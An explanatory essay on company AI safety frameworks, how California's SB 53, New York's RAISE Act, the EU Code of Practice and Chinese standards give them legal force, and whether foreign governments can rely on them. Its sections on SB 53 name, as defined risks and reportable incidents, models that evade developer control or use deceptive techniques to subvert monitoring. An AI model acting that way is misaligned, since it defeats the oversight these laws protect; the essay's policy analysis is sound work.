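# Making company AI safety frameworks legally binding, and whether other states can rely on them

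## Company safety frameworks and the laws built on them

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These documents cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and address large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

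Companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023, when no law required them. California, New York and the European Union have since attached legal duties to such frameworks, and China has written its own national AI safety standards. Lawyers call it codification when a voluntary promise gains legal force. Codification may protect the people who live under the law, and it may also matter to governments elsewhere, which have to guess how much restraint another country's companies will actually show.

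### What a framework contains

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), safety frameworks typically describe how the company looks for and assesses risks, what thresholds it has set, what safeguards it will apply, when it would pause, and who inside the company decides. The core is an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of capability, a stated safeguard must be in place. The paper recommends that a company that cannot provide the safeguard stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

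The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy had such a rule for weapons. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing it triggered protections that Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3, which combined tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and a thief would need to copy) with stronger barriers against users trying to get weapons help from the model. In the policy's first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from a British research centre, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

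Few frameworks are as definite as that example throughout. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept. Companies tended to write "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions, including whether to pause.

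The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Still, a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, which means that much of the vagueness is a choice.

### The voluntary promises

Companies made their first joint promises in Washington in July 2023, and a second group followed in September. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard unreleased model weights, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to publish a report on each significant new model. The document contained no thresholds and no promise to hold a model back. Commitments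 that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's existing best. The companies intended the commitments to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which extended the idea of a threshold to companies in several countries. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, G42 of Abu Dhabi and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai.

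The Seoul text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes well beyond the Washington one. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it had chosen them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, and to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025. Safety frameworks had been the habit of a few laboratories, and that last promise made them something like an industry format. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the list three days before the French summit. That made twenty signatories, twelve of which had published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues made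 their assessment.

Most Chinese developers stayed out of the Seoul list, though the organisers had approached them, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. They made a promise of their own instead. On 24 December 2024, seventeen companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. That date comes from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation; the entry in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has 1 December, probably as a stand-in for the month. The signatories were:

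- the large technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine;
- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai;
- the older AI and security companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and 360;
- two state telecoms businesses, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

The Chinese text closely resembles the Seoul one, in places word for word, and Singer concludes that its drafters used Seoul as their model. Its signatories promise red-teaming before release, a dedicated safety team with a named leader, and openness about what their models can and cannot do. They promise more than the Seoul signatories on data and infrastructure security, and they specifically address open-source releases. The Chinese companies also undertake to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but unlike the Seoul signatories,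 they set no red line beyond which they promise to withhold a model. Singer suggests this is because Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy, and red lines looked too restrictive to a government still trying to overcome the reputation left by its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The Chinese commitments had more state backing than the Western ones. The alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and a think tank under that ministry asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out their commitments. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, but noted that nobody could enforce the commitments.

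### Four legal instruments

Four instruments now cover some of this ground with varying degrees of legal force.

| Instrument | Issuer | Legal status | Date of effect | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission, from a draft by independent experts | Voluntary code through which a company can show that it meets the binding AI Act | Published 10 July 2025; the Act's duties for these companies apply from 2 August 2025 | Companies that sign; the safety framework duties concern models with "systemic risk" |
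| GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | China's national standards authorities; the committee TC260 drafted it | Recommended national standard, which can bind in practice when regulators apply it | 1 November 2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China |
| SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | State of California | Statute | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train; the framework duty falls only on those whose group had over $500 million in revenue the year before |
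| RAISE Act | State of New York | Statute | Signed 19 December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | The same two size tests as in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

The California legislature openly based SB 53 on what companies were already doing. In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it noted that the major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". It also found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so it made reporting mandatory and standardised. The eighth finding in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this almost word for word. The likeness is deliberate. According to the law firm Davis Polk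 (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's.

SaferAI's scores support the legislators' view that the frameworks are uneven, and also suggest a problem with the remedy. Both states require a large developer to follow its own framework, but let the company choose the thresholds and safeguards. If the framework is full of phrases like "as appropriate", the legal duty is just as vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

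In Europe, the Code of Practice links company promises to law. Its signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, a framework that meets listed criteria. GovAI considers company frameworks a foundation for the European rules and both American statutes.

China fits the pattern less well. The standard in the table belongs to a registration system that dates from rules of July 2023, almost a year and a half before the industry alliance's commitments, so it did not grow out of a promise about catastrophic risk. Developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them with the government, and 302 systems had been registered by the end of 2024, according to that year's review in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing and says the tests focus on content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.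 But Singer traces the country's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations that the same alliance made in 2019 and 2020, alongside an industry pledge, and he thinks the 2024 commitments could foreshadow regulation too.

### Why a promise alone may not be enough

A company can withdraw a unilateral promise without anyone else's consent. The Seoul signatories reserved this right in their text, under which their approaches "may evolve" as long as they give their reasons publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its announcement of the change describes its policy as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic 2026). An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

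Competition can loosen a framework without any change to its wording. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so when one company lowers its standard, these companies can lower theirs too. The researchers also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

Making a framework legally binding is supposed to make this kind of retreat harder. Does it make retreat hard enough that a foreign government has reason to rely on the company's restraint?

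### The public at home and governments abroad

Whether other states can rely on these frameworks is a separate question from whether the law makes people at home safer. Californians gain from SB 53 if it pushes the weaker companies to write better frameworks, or if it gets news of an accident to state officials while they can still act on it. Both can happen even if every company keeps a good deal of discretion and rewrites its framework once a year. To make Californians safer, the law only has to improve companies' practice overall.

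A foreign government needs something more specific than a general improvement in American practice. Suppose officials in Beijing must decide whether to let Chinese developers release a model with strong hacking abilities, or have them hold it back on the understanding that American companies are doing the same. The officials want to know whether a particular company will keep to its threshold when a release would be very profitable, whether they would find out if it did not, and whether the law will still be in force next year. American officials have the same reasons to wonder about Chinese standards. Both sides want a credible commitment, one that others can believe because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

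A law can protect a state's own residents without reassuring other states. Incident reports under SB 53 go to a California state office and are exempt from the state's public records law. That may be enough for an emergency planner in Sacramento, but a foreign ministry learns nothing from the reports. Conversely, a crude ban that outsiders could easily check might reassure another state while doing little about the risks residents face.

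The promises and laws so far are mostly addressed to domestic audiences. Under the Seoul commitments, which are international, companies promise to share information too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors". The only governments the text names among these are home governments, those of the countries where the companies are headquartered. The Chinese companies' commitments come closer to addressing foreigners, at least in translation. In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, issued an expanded version of them, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), with a new promise of international cooperation. Its English text presents self-discipline as a foundation for the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese text beside it refers only to the trust of society.

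The legislative findings in California's SB 53 cover consumers, the public and public authorities, but not foreign states. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A state legislature has good reasons to stay out of federal affairs. But a foreign defence ministry may well worry more about what the American government does with a frontier model than about anything the company does, and SB 53 offers it no assurance about the government's actions.

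## How legal force could make a promise believable to another state

Governments have long had trouble believing each other's promises. A government that promises to defend an ally may change its mind when war comes, and the ally has no court to turn to. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to argue that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands, so that it can no longer easily back out (summarised in Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

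Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, usually because people at home would then punish them. They sink costs when they spend money in advance that they can't recover whatever they do next, for example by mobilising troops. Either can persuade a rival, because a leader who did not mean the promise would be less willing to do it. In the equilibria of Fearon's model (the outcomes in which no player gains by changing course alone), leaders never bluff with either.

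AI developers can both sink costs and tie their hands. A company that spends heavily on a safety team and on guarding its model weights has sunk a cost, and outsiders may reasonably conclude that it takes the risks seriously. But it has already spent the money by the time it has a dangerous and lucrative model ready for sale, so the spending gives it little reason to hold that model back. A law that fines a company for breaking its own safety framework ties the company's hands. The company pays no fine while it complies, but would owe one if it sold the model in breach of its framework.

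In Fearon's account, though, leaders choose to tie their hands, and rivals can learn something about their intentions from that choice. California's SB 53 binds every developer above a certain size, willing or not, so the fact that it covers a company reveals nothing about that company's intentions. The law can make the company's promise more believable only by changing the consequences of breaking it.

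### What a breach costs the company

Suppose a company has promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, and would gain an amount G by releasing it early. On a simple account, the company keeps its promise if

G < q(F + L) + R

Here q is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach, F is the fine, and L is any other loss from the legal case, such as lawyers' fees or damaging emails that come out in court. R is the loss of reputation, which can lead customers to leave, researchers to resign and officials to stop trusting the company. R is outside the bracket because people can turn on a company that no regulator has punished. It is best treated as an expected loss that allows for the chance that they never hear of the breach.

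A voluntary promise is backed mostly by R. A law adds q(F + L), of which the fine, F, is the easiest part to measure. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Some secondary sources wrongly give the cap as $10 million, possibly confusing it with New York's original cap for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a 2026 amendment cut that cap from $10 million to $1 million, and the cap for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models.

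These can all be compared with OpenAI's annualised revenue, which its finance chief said passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026). Revenue of $20 billion a year is about $38,000 a minute.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | about 26 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | about 26 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | about 79 minutes |
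| New York before the amendment, later violations | $30 million | about 13 hours |
| European Union, 3% of turnover | $600 million | about 11 days |

These times are based on revenue rather than profit, so they understate the burden of a fine. The American caps are fixed sums that matter less as a company grows, while the European cap rises with its size.

An invented example shows how this affects the condition above. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue expects an early release to add a tenth to one month's revenue, so G is about $167 million. If q is 0.5 and we ignore L and R for now, the expected fine for one violation in California is $500,000, less than a three-hundredth of the gain. A court would have to count more than 300 separate violations before the fine alone deterred the company. The European maximum gives an expected fine of $300 million, which is enough to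 deter the company unless q drops below about 0.28.

Under the two American statutes, nearly all the deterrence has to come from L and R. L is unlikely to be large, because only the Attorney General can sue under California's penalty section and New York's statute, as Morrison Foerster notes, expressly rules out a private right of action. Other laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, could add to what a company has to pay.

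That leaves reputation, and a law may make a breach more damaging to a state's reputation even when its fines are trivial. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) makes this argument about a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement obliges countries that accept it to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary bills abroad, such as payments for imports. The IMF has formal remedies against countries that break the rule but uses them very sparingly, so F is close to zero. Simmons argues that accepting the rule still makes a reversal more damaging, because it sets a clear standard, exposes the country to regular consultations with IMF staff, and gives outsiders such as foreign firms and governments grounds to complain.

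Something similar could happen to an AI company. Critics can accuse a company that breaks a voluntary promise of hypocrisy, but if the promise has legal force, they can accuse it of breaking the law. That accusation may matter more to a large customer's compliance department or an official awarding a contract, though nobody has measured how much more.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Some laws add much more to q, L and R than others. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) judge how legal an arrangement is by three properties. Obligation means a rule legally binds the actors, so others can judge their conduct against the law. Precision means the rule unambiguously defines what it requires or forbids. Delegation means third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each property is a matter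 of degree and can vary independently of the others.

Their standard example of hard law is a domestic statute. If Congress caps emissions of a pollutant, the cap binds people in the United States and sets a definite limit, which courts and agencies apply. SB 53 is also binding, and a prosecutor can enforce it in court. It is less precise than the emissions cap because each company sets its own thresholds.

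Laws this vague can still be effective. Abbott and colleagues point to the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, and to the original competition rules of the European Economic Community, both of which combined loose wording with strong courts or agencies. Over time, judgments and regulations turned the few imprecise European articles into a rich body of law. Abbott and colleagues regard many arrangements of this type as virtually equal to full hard law. AI framework laws could develop in the same way if prosecutors bring cases or regulators write rules, and the New York office that oversees the RAISE Act has broad power to write rules.

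Hostile governments have tended to bind each other with precise rules and to give outsiders little authority over them. Abbott and colleagues class the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as high on obligation and precision and low on delegation. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was also binding and quite precise, and gave almost no authority to anyone else. This suits rivals because neither would trust the other's judges, but each can judge for itself whether the other has broken an exact rule. The AI statutes instead combine loose standards with strong delegation, and the prosecutors and judges who give the standards meaning all belong to the company's home country. A foreign ministry cannot bring a case itself, so if the Attorney General would rather not weaken a local company in the middle of a race, q falls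 and the ministry can do nothing about it.

Abbott and colleagues also deliberately keep a rule's strictness out of their definition. A non-binding declaration can contain the same demands as a treaty. The Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models had no legal force, while SB 53 is binding but prescribes no threshold. Giving a promise more legal force does not by itself make it stricter, and may weaken it if companies write more cautiously once a prosecutor can quote them. There may still be good reasons to accept softer rules. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements. Nobody can yet measure AI's dangers well, so a legislature that wrote exact thresholds into a statute might well choose the wrong ones.

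### Whether a legislature's promise is firmer

Statutes are made by legislatures, and scholars of international relations disagree about whether a legislature's involvement makes a state's promises more or less credible. The traditional worry is that democratic leaders cannot sustain a commitment for long because voters change their minds. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, argues that much about the values and institutions of liberal democracies should instead help their commitments last, and finds support for this in military alliances. Martin (2000), in *Democratic Commitments*, disputes the related view that dictators have the advantage because they can bluff and don't need to consult anyone. She argues that legislatures, and especially the openness of their proceedings, make the international commitments a country does make more credible.

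The openness of lawmaking matters for AI laws too. A foreign embassy can read every draft of California's SB 53, see which companies lobbied against it, and follow any attempt to repeal it. When a company revises its own framework, outsiders may learn of the change only after management has decided on it.

Martin (2003) argues in *The President and International Commitments* that an American president signals an intention to comply with an agreement by submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Winning the required two-thirds majority takes far more time and effort than making the agreement on executive authority alone, which a president can often do. By that logic, a statute is a stronger signal than the pledges companies made at the White House in 2023, which required no vote. The comparison is limited because Martin's president is signalling to a treaty partner what the president's own government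 will do, whereas California's legislators were making rules for companies.

Simmons, however, found that among countries bound by Article VIII between 1982 and 1995, how democratic a country was had practically no effect on whether it broke the rule. By contrast, an increase of two standard deviations in a country's rule-of-law reputation score lowered the predicted probability of a breach by 45 percentage points. This is one rule about currency, and other fields may differ, but it suggests that a foreign official should worry less about how democratic a country is than about whether its officials usually apply its laws.

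Domestic politics affects both how firmly a government is bound by its promises and how much foreigners can see of its workings. Cowhey (1993) makes both points about Japan and the United States in *Domestic Institutions and the Credibility of International Commitment*.

### When another state should rely on the promise

A foreign government deciding whether to rely on a company's restraint is making a bet. Take again the officials in Beijing who must decide whether Chinese developers should hold back models with strong hacking abilities. Let p be their belief that the American company will hold back too. B is what China gains from relying on the company if it does, and C is what China loses from relying on it if it does not, both compared with not relying at all. Relying pays on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

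p > C / (B + C)

The belief p has to exceed 0.5 if the loss C equals the benefit B, and 0.8 if C is four times B. Officials who fear that a mistake could leave their networks open to a rival's hackers will probably require a high p.

Several things have to happen for the law to make the company hold back, and p can be calculated from the chance of each. The numbers here are invented.

- The law survives the period in question: 0.8.
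- If the law survives, the company's framework keeps its present content: 0.7.
- If the law survives and the framework keeps its content, the company complies: 0.9.

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50, far below 0.8. A larger fine would do little to close the gap, because it mainly affects compliance, the last number, and even perfect compliance would raise the product to only 0.56. If all three numbers were equal, each would have to be about 0.93 for the product to reach 0.8.

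The product slightly understates the chance of restraint, because the company might hold back even without a legal duty. Suppose it would do so with probability 0.3 if the legislature repealed the law or if the company itself had watered down its framework. Those two cases have a combined probability of 0.44, so they add 0.13 and raise p to about 0.64. The law then more than doubles the chance of restraint, from 0.3 to 0.64. That is a large improvement for people at home, but a foreign government that needs a probability of 0.8 should make the same decision as if the law did not exist.

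China could lower the threshold by risking less. If Chinese developers kept working on their models and only delayed releasing them for three months, C might shrink to about the size of B. The threshold would then fall to 0.5, which is below 0.64. Partial legal assurance may therefore support small, short acts of reciprocal restraint even if it cannot support large ones.

Officials should estimate these probabilities for the moment when the promise is hardest to keep. Competition that makes an early release profitable also gives the company a reason to rewrite its framework and legislators a reason to relax the law. If officials relied on the compliance record from years with less competition, all three estimates would be too optimistic.

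### Do legal commitments constrain, or only attract the willing?

All of this assumes that a legal commitment changes what the promiser does, but it may only reveal who would have behaved well anyway. Political scientists have debated this using data on Article VIII, which suits the question because countries choose whether to accept it.

Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reanalysed Simmons's yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of country-years (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for countries that had not. Economic conditions explain part of that gap, but von Stein reports that Simmons controlled for them and still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

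Von Stein compares this with a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If those who take it differ from the rest to begin with, doctors can learn little about the drug from their later health. The countries that signed also differed from the rest beforehand. In roughly the last four years before signing, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and they already behaved much like countries that had signed. This was partly because the IMF generally urged countries to lift their restrictions before signing.

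Some influences on a country's decision to sign are hard to measure, such as its government's determination to open the economy. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signatory restricts payments, and one for whether a non-signatory does. Each includes a term for unmeasured influences. If the unmeasured influences that lead a country to sign also keep it from restricting payments, the signing and restriction terms are negatively correlated, and an ordinary regression mistakes the effect of those influences for an effect of the treaty. On a scale from −1 to 1, she estimated the correlation at −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

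With this correction, signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII acts mainly as a screen, because qualifying for it takes enough effort to deter governments that do not expect to comply.

In the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, governments that expect to break it should stay away, so evidence that a treaty screens is not evidence that it fails to constrain. They added that good behaviour before signing might itself be an effect of the treaty, as governments prepare to meet a duty they intend to accept. Von Stein's answer was that a government trying to build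 a reputation would hardly relax after signing, yet countries were considerably less likely to have restrictions in the year they signed than in later years.

Their statistical criticism is more serious. Von Stein's model included a marker for every year after a country had signed. Only signatories can have that marker, so it predicts signing perfectly, and no correct estimate then exists for the method she used. Simmons and Hopkins also removed only the correction for selection from her model, and the estimated first-year effect rose just from about 10 points to 14. Most of the drop from the original 27 points must therefore come from her other choices, above all how she accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

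For their own estimate, they took 66 six-year stretches of history in which a country signed in the fifth year, and searched 1,634 other stretches for close matches in which the country did not sign. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. The matched pairs had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They were also similar in their openness to foreign capital and their membership of the world trade system, which served as signs of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

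Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, which was von Stein's concern, and the interval is wide. The comparison also ends one year after signing, so it does not test her finding that the effect fades. When Simmons and Hopkins reran her model, the effect was about 2 points or less from the third year on, with or without the correction for selection. They think the first few years shape what a country does later. It seems fair to conclude that accepting Article VIII did restrain governments at first, probably by 10 to 25 points, but how long the effect lasted is much less clear.

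A state deciding whether to rely on a promise can learn from screening what the promiser was like when it signed. That may be enough while nothing important changes, but only constraint helps if circumstances do change. Frontier AI companies face rapidly changing competition, and Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years.

### What carries over from states to companies

SB 53, like Article VIII, requires behaviour that began before the legal duty did. Good compliance in SB 53's early years would therefore be weak evidence that the law restrains anyone, just as good behaviour by Article VIII countries was weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

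Selection works differently under the two kinds of AI law. A country could stay out of Article VIII, but a large developer cannot opt out of SB 53. It can still choose what to promise in its framework, and a cautious company will promise only what it expects to do anyway. The European Code of Practice is closer to a treaty, because companies decide whether to sign. A foreign government could learn something about a company from its signature, but only if signing demands enough to deter companies that do not intend to comply. The IMF's entry test was demanding, since it usually expected a country to lift most of its restrictions before signing.

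AI companies, like countries, are probably more likely to break a commitment when their peers do. In Simmons's data, when regional violations of Article VIII rose by two standard deviations, the predicted probability that a country would break it rose by 62 percentage points. Her explanation is that investors find it hard to punish many offenders at once and tend to read a widespread breach as a sign of hard times. Several AI companies already measure their risks against what competitors have released. If one of them broke its framework and faced no consequences, the others would have less reputation to lose by breaking theirs.

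In other ways, companies should be easier to bind than states. A court can order a company to pay, whereas the IMF mostly relies on persuasion. But outsiders knew far more about the IMF's members than they know about AI companies. The IMF publishes data on each country's payment restrictions, so anyone can infer whether a country is complying. There is no comparable public record of what companies find when they test unreleased models. A statistician also couldn't repeat the study on AI companies, because there are only a handful of large developers and the laws are only a few years old. And a company can't undo the release of a model's weights the way a country can lift a payment restriction after a bad year.

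The largest difference may be in who punishes a violation. In Simmons's account, investors and traders lose money when a government restricts payments, so they take their business elsewhere. An AI company's investors may profit from an early release, and its customers may welcome it. The people who would bear the harm, many of them in other countries, may have no business with the company to withdraw.

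## California and New York: a duty to follow one's own published framework

California's SB 53 legally requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves, which state officials do not approve first. New York copied this arrangement in the final version of the RAISE Act and added a supervisory office that can make rules.

### Which risks and companies California's law covers

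In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
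- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This excludes many harms. A model that helped fraudsters rob a million people one by one would not count, because no single incident would be large enough. A model that only repeated weapons information already public in much the same form would not count either. The act also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a defence contract could override some of the developer's duties.

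California's law has two tiers. Every developer above the computing threshold, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, which are also above the revenue threshold, must have a framework too. Only they face penalties under the law's civil penalty section, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under that section.

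### The ten matters in a framework

Under section 22757.12, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
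3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff actually carry out these processes;
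10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company has to address all ten, but the state sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for legislators shortly before the final vote, describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Two companies could both comply even if one set a cautious threshold for help with biological weapons and the other set a very permissive one.

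The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to prepare safety protocols and a way to shut the model down before training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected, among other things, that it focused on the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic uses of those models. He then convened a group of experts, whose report emphasised transparency. SB 53 follows parts of that report. Anthropic supported the new bill partly because it relied on disclosure instead of what the company called "prescriptive technical mandates".

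SB 53 is nevertheless more than a disclosure law, because it requires a company to "comply with" its published framework. The company has to carry out the plans in that framework for as long as they remain there. Under a pure disclosure law, it could publish an accurate account of its plans and later drop them without violating the law.

### Statements, internal use and incidents

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and what else it did to fulfil its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document companies already tend to publish with a new model.

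The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone make nerve agents, and an outside researcher later shows that it can. If the company had tested the model competently and found nothing, the exemption would probably protect it. An executive who sincerely believed the claim but had never asked whether anyone had tested the model would have a much weaker defence. The ban also covers interviews and blog posts, so a company with a cautiously worded framework still takes a legal risk if it makes bolder claims elsewhere.

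Transparency reports cover only released models, but a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office.

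Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which SB 53 defines as any of four things:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

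The first three kinds require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of California's most capable model but nobody had yet been harmed, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. Other governments would have good reason to want to know, since the thieves could run the model anywhere. Only the fourth kind covers a near miss, and it requires both deception by the model and a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk.

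A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and can amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, though the office does not have to review their reports.

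### Whistleblowers and the Attorney General

An outsider can rarely tell whether a company has followed its internal procedures, so SB 53 protects some of the employees who can, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a violation or danger. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

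SB 53's protection for people who report violations fills a gap that Newsom's experts had identified. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that released a model against its own safety policy might not have broken any law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework, so an engineer who reports this is now reporting an illegal act.

Employees who suffer retaliation for making a report can go to court themselves. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

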